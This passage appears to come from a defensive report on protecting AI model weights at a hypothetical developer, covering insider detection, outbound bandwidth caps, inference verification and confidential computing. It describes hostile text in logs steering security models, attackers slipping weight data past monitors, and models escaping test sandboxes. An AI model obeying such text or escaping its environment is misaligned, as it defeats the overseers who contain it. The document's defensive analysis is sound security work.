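Office networks have natural places for monitoring, such as the connection to the internet, but in a training cluster most traffic flows between machines inside the building. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that standard security guidance relies on inspection points that don't exist in the networks between accelerators. Its *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) adds that monitoring tools from ordinary IT may not be able to handle the volume of traffic. GPUDirect RDMA transfers also bypass the CPU, so monitoring software running on the CPU doesn't capture their contents. Larch can still record which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. These records are far smaller than a copy of the traffic.

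Hardware fails every day in the largest clusters, and a failure can look like an attack. A server that stops sending logs may have crashed, or an intruder may have turned the logs off. Its replacement has unfamiliar hardware, starts with different firmware, requests a key from the KMS and loads a checkpoint. Each of these events would be suspicious at any other time. If the security team suppressed alarms during repairs, an intruder could avoid detection by causing a failure.

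It's safer to compare each alarm with other records. If a server loads a checkpoint, the job scheduler should show a job that needs it, and if a part was replaced, the maintenance system should show who replaced it. These checks can remove many false alarms without discarding real ones, as long as an intruder can't also edit the scheduler's records.

Training clusters routinely transfer large amounts of data, both as checkpoints and as gradients, which the accelerators exchange in bursts. Some developers train one model across several data centres, which sends a lot of data out of each building. The size of a transfer is therefore a poor sign of theft inside the cluster. Its destination is a better one, because a checkpoint should normally go only to a few storage systems and the machines running the job.

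Automated detection is hardest in research. Engineers on a production service do similar things every week, but researchers try new methods, read unfamiliar datasets, open models to study their weights, and work at night when accelerators are free. AI agents add to the difficulty because they can access many files and systems in a few minutes. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related security alarms rose 685% between February and June 2026, and 94.1% of them were noise. Keeping research and production on separate systems would let Larch use strict rules in production, where almost any change is suspicious, and accept more false alarms in research. A TEE also makes monitoring harder because it hides a program's activity from the host's monitoring software as well as from attackers.

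### Slow insiders and hostile text

A patient insider can steal a model without doing anything that looks unusual. Suppose one of Larch's engineers copies 2 GB a day from a 400 GB checkpoint. Copying the whole file takes 200 days, and each day's copying looks like normal work. If the detector keeps updating its baseline, the engineer can gradually copy more each day, and the detector will come to treat the larger amount as normal.

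The detector can keep a running total of how much of each model every person has read, without resetting it each week. After 50 days, the engineer has read a quarter of the checkpoint, which is a strong signal if nobody else in the same job has read more than 1%. The total has to include everything a person reads through any account or AI agent, because an insider may use several.

Language models have trouble with long time spans because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of how well models detect insiders, covers 51 days of synthetic records but shows them to the model in a moving seven-day window. Larch's engineer would have copied only 14 GB in a window of that length. A system that uses language models therefore needs ordinary software to keep the long-term totals and pass them to the model with each alarm.

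Some insider cases depend on facts that no log contains, such as whether a manager asked for files to be copied. Investigators have to ask staff about these facts, and staff will soon stop cooperating if an automated system wrongly accuses them.

Attackers could also mislead language models that read logs, because logs contain text that attackers can influence, including file names, account names and web requests. An attacker could use this text to claim that the activity is an approved test, or to tell the model to dismiss the alarm. Guo and Tomlinson consider language models particularly vulnerable to such instructions because these models usually have to process untrusted input. Adding more agents may not solve the problem. In AIDA, for example, the agent that challenges a decision and the agent that judges it read the same evidence, so the same text could mislead both.

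There isn't much evidence about how often this would work against a security agent. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) acknowledges that it doesn't test attacks designed to evade language models, so a good score on it is weak evidence of safety against someone who knows a model will read the logs. Larch can limit the damage in several ways:

- The agent can read logs but has no power to change permissions, turn off detectors or delete records.
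- It checks any claim of approval against the system that grants approvals, not against text in a log.
- Alarms from decoys and from the KMS always go to a person, whatever the agent concludes.
- Testers regularly plant misleading text in copies of old logs and check whether the agent's decisions change.

### Responding without halting a training run

Some responses have to be automatic because theft can be quick. Copying a 400 GB model out over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes just over five minutes, so an analyst who needs ten minutes to check an alarm would be too late.

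But a wrong response can be expensive. Suppose Larch has 10,000 accelerators that cost $3 an hour each, and halting a training run wastes two hours, including the work since the last checkpoint. Each halt then costs $60,000. If a theft would cost $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, halting the run makes financial sense only if the halt would prevent the theft and the alarm has more than a one in 1,300 chance of being real. With one intrusion a year, only one in 4,300 of the two-stage detector's alarms would be real, so halting the run for every alarm would cost more than it saved. With an intrusion every day, 8% of the alarms would be real, but more than 100 two-hour halts a day would leave no time for training.

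Automatic halts also create a new way to attack. Someone who knows what triggers the alarm can stop the training run whenever they like, without stealing anything.

An old answer to the base-rate problem is to wait before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because responding to every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting works if the intruder needs days to reach the weights, but not if the copying has already started. For urgent alarms, an immediate response that is cheap and easy to reverse is better. If suspending an account for an hour costs $200 of an engineer's time, it makes sense even when only one alarm in 390,000 is real, again assuming it would stop the theft.

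| Alarm | Automatic response | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a decoy login | End that user's sessions and suspend the account | Whether to start a wider investigation |
| A checkpoint goes to an unapproved destination | Pause the transfer | Whether to allow it |
| A server's firmware changes unexpectedly | Withhold new keys and remove the server from the job | Whether to check every similar server |
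| Training machines communicate in an unusual way | Save the logs and protect recent checkpoints | Whether to halt the run |

Removing one server disrupts training much less than halting the whole run, if the training software can continue without it. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique called dynamic replay, in which the remaining machines repeat only the part of a training step that the lost machine was working on. Developers already need this for hardware failures, so the security team can use it too. If the developer suspects that someone has tampered with the model, the team may have to go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering began.

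Guo and Tomlinson also recommend that a person give final approval for actions with serious consequences. For a training run, Larch needs to decide in advance who can order a halt at any hour and what evidence they must have. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends written response plans for events specific to AI, such as stolen weights and altered checkpoints, and warns that recovery may take a long time.

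Larch can usually stop a theft without interrupting the training run. Accelerators in a single data centre need to communicate with each other and with storage, but they have little reason to send data outside. Larch can therefore block outgoing transfers for an hour while the team investigates and training continues. A false alarm then delays a few files instead of wasting the work of 10,000 accelerators.

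## Limiting and checking what leaves the protected zone

An outbound limit permanently caps how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time. It slows a thief even if every detector misses the theft, whereas an hour-long block on outgoing transfers helps only if an alarm goes off first. RAND asks for an outbound cap in hardware at SL4. The cap suits model weights unusually well because they are so large.

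### How long the weights take to leave

Suppose Larch's next model has a trillion weights of 8 bits each. They take up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Copying them out takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

A cap can't protect keys or research ideas, though. Even at the slower speed, a 32-byte key would get through in about a quarter of a millisecond.

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Developers normally compress a model to work well immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam was only 1.6%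 lower. The paper reports this as 16-fold compression, though 16 ÷ 1.15 is closer to 14. Larch's weights start at 8 bits, so the same method would make them about seven times smaller.

| Bits per weight | Size of the copy | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 2 minutes | 19 minutes | 13 days |
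| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 28 hours |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-weight Llama model might still work when compressed to 0.1 bits per weight, because the compressed numbers stayed close to the originals, but they didn't test the quality of its answers. A 7-billion-weight model at 1.52 bits per weight, with much less repair training, scored 48.5% on an exam where guessing gives 25%. Larch should still plan for the second row. To make a 144 GB copy take 93 days, it would have to lower the cap from 1 megabit per second to about 0.14.

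The cap also has to apply to the zone's total outgoing traffic. If Larch allowed each of 10,000 servers to send 1 megabit per second, together they could send 10 gigabits per second, and an intruder who controlled all of them could split the weights among the servers and send out the full set in 13 minutes.

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. This is reasonable if the thief wants to run the model immediately, since each layer depends on the one before. But their experiments show that training can repair a badly damaged model, so a thief who has 95% of the weights may not need the rest. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large model, and Larch shouldn't assume that it has prevented the theft if it stops the copying near the end.

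A cap on outbound data slows a theft, which gives detectors more time to notice it. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing a theft each day, a theft that takes *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 5% chance of detection per day, a 93-day theft goes unnoticed less than 1% of the time, while a 13-day theft goes unnoticed about half the time. The fixed chance is a simplification, because a slower theft may be harder to notice on any given day.

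Brown and colleagues compared three defences against this kind of theft: making weights harder to compress, changing them over time, and adding a hidden watermark. They favour the watermark because it takes few resources and is reasonably robust. It could help an owner prove where a stolen model came from, but it can't stop the theft.

### Anthropic's outbound limits

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level in its own safety policy, separate from RAND's SL3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes "preliminary" outbound limits on the computing environments that hold the weights. Security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. Anthropic called this control experimental, though it took many of its other new controls from established practice elsewhere.

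Anthropic found that setting the limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems, which also helped its detection and response teams. Other developers would probably see the same benefit first, because they need to know how much legitimate traffic to allow before they can choose a sensible limit.

The company planned to lower the limits until even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also said that it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and that the limits were a step in that direction. The document gives no speeds, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for Anthropic's models. ASL-3 also doesn't cover the strongest attackers, including states that target the company specifically and insiders who can get access to systems that process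 the weights.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as keeping the ASL-3 protections for all the company's models. Outbound limits were still in place that summer. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report, lists them among ten controls on access to the weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so the limits may have exceptions that outsiders don't know about. Anthropic also acknowledged that neither it nor any other leading developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown exploits.

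### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by putting every system that needs direct access to the weights inside a "Weight Enclave". Here "enclave" means an isolated network within one building, and the TEEs on its accelerators are a separate layer of protection. Training, running the model, fine-tuning and research on the model's internals all take place there. A larger network surrounds the enclave. It is for staff and for experiments that don't need the weights, and it has no connection to the internet.

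Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, so an intruder who takes over the software can't raise the limit. The draft's *Prevent Exfiltration* control assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where it isn't. It also suggests ways to save bandwidth. A developer could move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or remove a model's written reasoning and send out only the answer. A powerful model could also send a short experiment plan to a weaker model outside, which would carry it out.

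One megabit per second may be enough for internal use. At two bytes per token, that rate allows about 5.4 billion tokens a day, or 5.4 million for each of 1,000 researchers. It is only an example, because the draft hasn't set a speed and lists the thresholds for a given model size and attacker among its *Open Questions*.

The cap makes it much harder to train one model at several sites. Under *Isolation of System Components*, another of the draft's controls, a developer may have Weight Enclaves in several buildings but may not connect them directly over a network. Data too large for the cap has to be moved on encrypted physical media, such as a locked case of drives.

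For a trillion-weight model, one set of gradients at two bytes each is 2 TB, which would take 185 days to send at 1 megabit per second. The data would fit on a single drive, but delivering it by courier would also be far too slow. If a training step takes 15 seconds, sites that combine their gradients after every step do so 5,760 times a day, while a courier might manage one exchange a day.

Thiergart and colleagues say such training may prove infeasible or may need very different methods. They give the speculative example of reinforcement learning (where a model learns from its scores on tasks) with sites exchanging gradients once a day on physical media. They are also unsure whether any encrypted long-distance link would be safe against the strongest states. Until someone shows that a daily exchange works, a developer who wants SL5 should plan to fit each large training run into one building.

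Even a developer with one site would need couriers for off-site backups, since a checkpoint is at least as large as the weights. Attackers could then target the couriers' drives. Larch could encrypt each drive with a different key and have the KMS release that key only to an attested TEE at the destination.

### Where caps stop working

A public service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at two bytes each, has to send out 2 TB daily, twice the size of Larch's weights. The cap would have to allow at least 185 megabits per second for those answers, and at that rate the uncompressed weights could be sent out in 12 hours.

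Real services can be much larger. Traffic through Google's API reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, or 92 TB at two bytes each.

This figure overstates what any one model sends out, because it covers many models and probably includes the prompts that customers send in. The Decoder similarly said that another Google total mostly reflected computing effort. But even if only one token in 100 were output from a single model of Larch's size, that model would send out 0.92 TB a day, almost the size of its weights.

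An outbound limit therefore works well for training, research and modest internal use, but it isn't enough for a busy public service. Moving that service into a Weight Enclave wouldn't solve the problem. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, left open whether developers at SL5 could keep serving models at all.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

An intruder who controls the server running the model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The total volume of traffic wouldn't change, so neither a cap nor a traffic monitor would catch it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking whether the answers are what the model should have produced.

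The randomness in a model's output is repeatable. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the server picks a candidate using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should pick the same token.

1. The gateway between the model and its users logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the model and code versions.
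2. A separate verification server secretly picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and answer and works out which token the model should have picked at each position.
4. It scores the differences, and the security team investigates large ones.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it because the verifier already has the whole text and can process every position in one pass. For short texts, its throughput is typically three to five times that of generation. The verifier also needs to check only a small sample. If a service sends 1 TB a day in 2 KB messages and 1% of them carry stolen data, checking 0.02% of the 500 million messages would catch about 1,000 of those carrying stolen data.

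Honest servers don't always produce matching tokens, however. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and the order depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the server returns. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest server was to return each token, given the seed and a realistic amount of rounding error. They label a token "dangerous" if it was unlikely and ranked low among the model's choices.

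This leads to a limit on leakage that doesn't depend on how the attacker hides the data. If the verifier would accept *k* different tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most log₂ *k* bits there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. Adding up these limits over an answer gives the most that could leak without detection.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, so stealing a model would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, a service that sends out 1 TB a day could leak a 1 TB model in about a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it.

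The paper gives the false alarm rate for this result as 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the body. If these are rates per token and errors are independent, a rate of 0.01% would flag about 5% of harmless 500-token answers, and a rate of 1% would flag about 99%. Anyone using the method should measure the rate on their own traffic.

The paper also proves three bounds on the leak. The most general holds even if the thief's outside accomplice knows the seed, and it limits the leak to the number of bits that the detection threshold permits. The other two assume the accomplice doesn't know the seed. In the experiments, rounding left a real choice at only about 2% of positions, usually between two tokens. With those values, one of these two bounds allows slightly more than 0.02 bits per token, provided the thief has limited time to search for useful answers. The other is supposed to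 be tighter, but the printed formula gives 0.86 bits for the same values, so it probably contains an error.

Whether the 200-fold slowdown is enough depends on compression and the size of the service. The table applies the 0.5% limit to Larch's model at two bytes per token. The first column counts only answers that the attacker both controls and receives, for example through fake accounts, because the attack requires both.

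| Usable tokens a day | 1 TB, no check | 1 TB, with the check | 144 GB, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 trillion | 16 minutes | 2.2 days | 7.5 hours |
| 1 trillion | 12 hours | 100 days | 14 days |
| 10 billion | 50 days | 27 years | 4 years |

The scenario in the top row is close to impossible, since the attacker would have to receive all of Google's API traffic. Even the bottom row, 1% of a trillion-token service's traffic, would require a great many accounts. Limits on how much each customer can receive therefore help, as do checks on whether supposedly separate customers are the same person.

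The proofs also depend on the attacker being unable to tamper with the logs, predict which answers the verifier will check, or send data by another route, such as the timing of replies, and on the verifier being honest. Someone who has broken into the main servers may be able to break into the verifier in the same way, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest protecting it with different software, an air gap or a TEE. A TEE suits the verifier well because the verifier processes only a sample of the traffic and can run slowly.

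### Combining evidence from many answers

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine scores from many tokens into one alarm. Stopping the service at the first dangerous token would run into the base-rate problem. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens harmlessly differed from the recomputed ones, but 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one such difference.

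Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above a set size and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often *A* is 1 on trusted traffic, and *λ* controls how much each answer changes the score. With *q* = 0.02 and *λ* = 10, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 10.8, and one without multiplies it by 0.8. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different size threshold.

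On harmless traffic, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the score does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is therefore at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raise the alarm at 200. They allow another 1 in 200 for a mistake in estimating *q*, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1%.

The monitor was tested on four open models with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers each. Attackers who knew the seed could stay closer to normal rounding noise, but they leaked less per token.

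| Attacker | Model | Bits leaked per token | Streams caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the seed | All four | 0.10 to 0.18 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 45.9% |
| Knows the seed | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-30B | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor typically caught attackers who didn't know the seed after 6 to 14 answers, and it never raised an alarm on harmless streams. Raising an alarm at the first dangerous token instead flagged at least 98% of harmless streams and missed every attacker who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues never recommended that rule, so the result counts against the simplest use of their scores more than against the scores themselves.

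Detection depends heavily on how noisy the model is. The two models that were hardest to protect had more large mismatches on harmless traffic. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights are used for each token, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. Larch would need to test its own model on its own servers, and reducing the rounding noise there would make attacks easier to detect.

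The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the software resemble those used for calibration. A security update that changes the order of calculations could require recalibration. An attacker who chooses the prompts might also find some that produce unusual amounts of noise.

Slow leaks matter most for small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B, leaking all 8 trillion bits of the weights would take about 270 trillion tokens. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. A thief who had already stolen the encrypted weights would need only that key to decrypt them. Larch's serving program should therefore erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights.

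The service can keep running after a mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues suggest withholding an answer that fails the check and generating it again, or slowing down the accounts or GPUs with the most suspicious tokens. The check can also find ordinary bugs, since a faulty server produces mismatches too, and this may make the check easier to justify.

### Copying the model's behaviour

A competitor can also imitate a model without breaking into anything, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Brown and colleagues note that such copies usually perform much worse than the original.

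Neither defence in this section stops distillation. The answers an attacker collects are exactly what the model should produce, so they pass verification. They are also small enough to leave quickly under a bandwidth limit. Anthropic's August report, as summarised in the blog post, puts the volume for a successful distillation attack at roughly 10,000 transcripts or more. If each were 10,000 tokens long, 10,000 transcripts would take up 200 MB and could leave in 27 minutes at 1 megabit per second.

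The defences have to make the answers less useful for training or find the customers who collect them. Anthropic summarises its models' reasoning before showing it to users. For Claude Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model to shorten and rephrase much of the text that Fable 5 writes between tool calls. Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models gained clearly less on coding and hacking tasks, but results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them. A developer that also verifies outputs has to check the text before it is rewritten, because the rewritten version won't match what the main model would produce.

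Finding customers who are distilling a model means looking for patterns across many requests and accounts, since a single distillation request can look like any other. Anthropic (2026) included distillation among seven kinds of misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and one case involved its most capable class of models. Better defences against distillation could put the weights at greater risk. The August report warns that stealing them becomes more attractive as developers close the other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

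## Combining the three tools and checking that they work

When a server fails attestation, the KMS withholds the key to the weights, and the refusal alerts the security team to possible tampering. Each tool produces information the others can use, so a developer gains more by connecting them than by running them separately. But the tools can also create problems for each other, because an enclave hides activity from defenders as well as attackers, and an AI model that can inspect every system is a valuable target.

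### How the tools help each other

The KMS is a good source of alarms because it handles so few requests. If the KMS at Larch, the developer in the earlier examples, gets 50 requests a day and 1% fail for harmless reasons, those failures cause one false alarm every two days, compared with 10,000 a day from the general detector in the earlier calculation.

Harmless failures often happen together. If Larch updated all 1,250 servers before adding the new program's measurement to the KMS policy, every server would fail. Grouping the failures by measurement would combine them into a single alarm.

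A failed request is rarely urgent, because the KMS has already refused the key. An unusual request that succeeds is more serious. An approved program might start on a server with no scheduled job, or ask for the key to an old checkpoint that no service uses. Someone with a stolen signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack, could forge a report that passes every cryptographic check, but the scheduler would have no job to match it. Larch should compare each request with the scheduler's records before releasing the key, and send any mismatch to a person.

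The enclave also makes AI review more useful. Larch can have several models read every line of a small loader each time it changes, which would be impractical for a whole operating system. Attestation then ensures that only the version they reviewed can get the key. Automated detection can help the reviewers decide which code to examine. For example, if the loader starts receiving malformed replies from one address, an attacker may be probing the code that handles them.

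The tools work best together if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose confidential computing stops 80% of attempted thefts and detection stops 70% of the rest. If the failures are independent, 6% of attempts succeed. But if one attacker in ten can take over an administrator account that controls both the KMS policy and the alarms, about 15% succeed. Raising the detection rate to 90% would only lower that to about 12%. Giving the two systems separate administrators could bring the figure back towards 6%.

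### What an enclave hides from defenders

Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a TEE disables breakpoints, execution traces and performance counters, so nobody can use them to watch the program inside. Security teams often rely on such tools to investigate an intrusion. Gekker and colleagues list two related barriers to deploying confidential AI: a lack of monitoring tools that work with enclaves, and uncertainty about how to respond to an incident without looking inside the enclave.

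One solution is for the program to report its own activity in restricted, signed logs. Each record has fixed fields, such as a time, an event code and a few counts, with no free text that might contain weights or customers' data. The program signs the records with a key that it generates inside the enclave, and numbers them so that missing records are obvious.

An intruder could also use a log to send data out of the enclave, so the log needs a size limit. At one 64-byte record a second, an intruder would need 71 years to send the 144 GB compressed copy of Larch's weights out of one enclave, but only three weeks if they controlled 1,250 enclaves. The system that receives the logs should therefore cap the total from all enclaves. It should also reject records with unexpected values, because a 32-byte key would fit in a single record.

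A signature shows which program wrote a record, but an intruder who has taken over the program can make it sign false records. A monitor in a separate enclave is harder to deceive. The gateway sends it a copy of each request and answer. The monitor checks them for signs of an attack and releases only an alarm code, so nobody at Larch has to read the customers' text. But the monitor also processes hostile text, so it needs as much review as the loader. A processor flaw could also expose both enclaves if they run on the same type of chip.

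Anthropic also has to balance privacy and monitoring for its business customers. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards combine automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

Larch can also monitor the enclave from outside. The host and the network can record how much data leaves, where it goes, how often the enclave restarts and which keys it requests. An intruder who controls only the program inside can't alter these records. But the records wouldn't reveal weights hidden in ordinary-looking answers, so Larch would still need to recompute a sample of the answers.

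After an alarm, investigators can't simply copy the enclave's memory, but they can start the same program in debug mode with dummy weights and replay the requests that came before the alarm. This works only if the gateway has saved those requests, so Larch has to decide in advance how long to keep them and who may read them. A service that promises to keep no requests couldn't use this method.

### Limiting what security models can do

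A security model needs source code and configuration files to search for flaws, and logs to investigate alarms. Someone who took over the model could use these to plan an attack. The list of flaws that Larch hasn't yet fixed would be especially useful to them, so Larch should guard it almost as carefully as its keys.

The model doesn't need access to the weights, since it can test the loader with dummy weights and the KMS with dummy keys. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each AI agent a short-lived identity with permissions for one task, instead of all the permissions of the employee who started it. An agent that checks Larch's loader could read a copy of the source code and run it on an isolated machine, but it couldn't reach the build system or the production logs, and its access would end with the task.

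Such isolation can fail. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. A partner's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told it had none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has since added software that detects an escape attempt, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's models, by contrast, used an unknown flaw to escape from a sealed environment.

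Actions with serious consequences, such as editing the KMS policy or installing firmware, still need a person's approval. RAND's rule that two people must approve sensitive changes loses much of its value if AI agents fill both roles. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data may have the same blind spots and fall for the same hostile text.

Human approval is also limited by reviewers' time. If agents asked for 200 approvals a day and each took three minutes to check, the reviewer would need ten hours, and would probably start approving requests without reading them. Larch should let agents take harmless, reversible actions on their own so that reviewers have time to check the rest.

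AI review can also complicate key release, because faster fixes mean more versions. If Larch released a new loader every week, it would have to approve 52 measurements a year and remove 52 old ones. If it forgot to remove one, a flawed version could still get the key. Software can remove each old measurement once every server has the new version, but people should still approve each new one.

### What to deploy first

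A TEE adds little protection if readable copies of the weights are on ordinary disks, or if one administrator can edit the KMS policy. Larch should fix these problems before it moves its models into enclaves. It should also start logging early, because the detectors need several weeks of records to learn what normal activity looks like.

| When | What to do | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | Delete extra copies of the weights, remove unnecessary access, block outgoing traffic by default, log key releases, require two people to change the KMS policy | Needs no new hardware, and the later steps depend on it |
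| First weeks | Have AI models review the loader and the KMS policy | Fixes are easier before the code runs in an enclave |
| Following months | Serve models from TEEs, set up reproducible builds, accept only listed processors, compare key requests with scheduled jobs | Needs new software and testing, but the chips already exist |
| Following months | Separate research from production, lower the outbound limit, run the first full red-team exercise | Larch first has to learn which traffic is legitimate |
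| Start now for use in several years | Specify tamper-resistant accelerators, shielded buildings and isolated networks for the weights | Chip makers and builders can't easily add these features later |

The first two periods are rough estimates, and a large company may need longer. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that included several of the measures in the first row. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and expanded its monitoring of servers. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams met their targets by early summer. Even without new hardware, this took two or three months and delayed most new product features.

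The work in the last row takes far longer, because chip makers need years to develop tamper-resistant accelerators and put them into production. The facilities also have to be built in stages. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't pre-train new ones, and finally full-scale data centres. A pilot could also house a model in an emergency, if it proves dangerous after training. Nevo expects the full-scale centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and to need government help.

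The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets the goal of letting US developers activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. That is realistic only if suitable chips and buildings already exist. A developer that waits until it has a dangerous model will have to protect the model with whatever hardware is available, so Larch should give chip makers its requirements now, even if it is unsure it will ever need SL5.

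### Four attacks on the combined system

The table assumes that Larch has finished everything except the last row of the deployment plan.

| Attack | Confidential computing | Model-augmented security | Automated detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen administrator password | Prevents the intruder from reading weights on the host. Misses the theft if the account alone can change the KMS policy | May notice beforehand that the account has too much access. Misses the login | Notices an unfamiliar machine, a policy change or the use of a decoy. Misses an intruder who imitates the administrator's habits |
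| Dishonest employee | Prevents copying by staff who have no direct access to the weights. Misses staff whose job requires that access | Notices some malicious code changes. Misses copying with approved tools | Notices an unusual running total of data read. Misses a conversation or a photographed screen |
| Tampered server | Prevents altered firmware from getting the key. Misses some devices on the memory bus | May find a firmware flaw before an attacker uses it. Misses added hardware | Notices unexpected firmware, or a key request with no matching job. Misses a device that only listens |
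| Poisoned build | Prevents a program with an unapproved measurement from getting the key. Misses a poisoned program that Larch has approved | Notices some malicious source code. Misses code that a compromised compiler adds | Notices connections to new addresses. Misses weights hidden in ordinary-looking answers |

Larch can cover many of these gaps with ordinary controls. Requiring two people to approve policy changes makes one stolen password much less useful. Guards and hardware inspections make it harder to attach a device to a server. Dishonest employees who need direct access to the weights are a harder problem. Larch can only limit how many people have that access, vet them and track how much they read.

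The poisoned build may be the most dangerous of the four, because the KMS treats the program as legitimate and releases the key. An independent build would reveal a compromised build machine, but not a compromised library that both builds use. In that case, Larch might still catch the theft by recomputing a sample of the answers, unless the verification server uses the same library and alters the answers in the same way. The verification server should therefore run different software from the main service.

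### Two incidents in October 2026

Attackers can also avoid the cluster. On 26 October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. The agents got in through third-party administration, sales, HR and IT software. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, internal messages, meeting transcripts and Slack discussions of Anthropic's advanced models.

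Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said that it never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security and hadn't disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data, in line with good research practice. No independent party has confirmed either account.

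Confidential computing around the weights doesn't protect HR software, and a developer usually can't scan a supplier's private source code. Detection worked at least in part. Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. It's unclear from the statement how long the agents had been inside by then, or whether "the same day" means the day of the first alarm or the day of Cathedral's report.

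Business systems can also help an attacker reach the weights later. Messages and staff records may reveal who administers the cluster and how those people write, which makes them easier to impersonate. A login that works for HR or sales software should therefore give no access to the KMS or the computing cluster.

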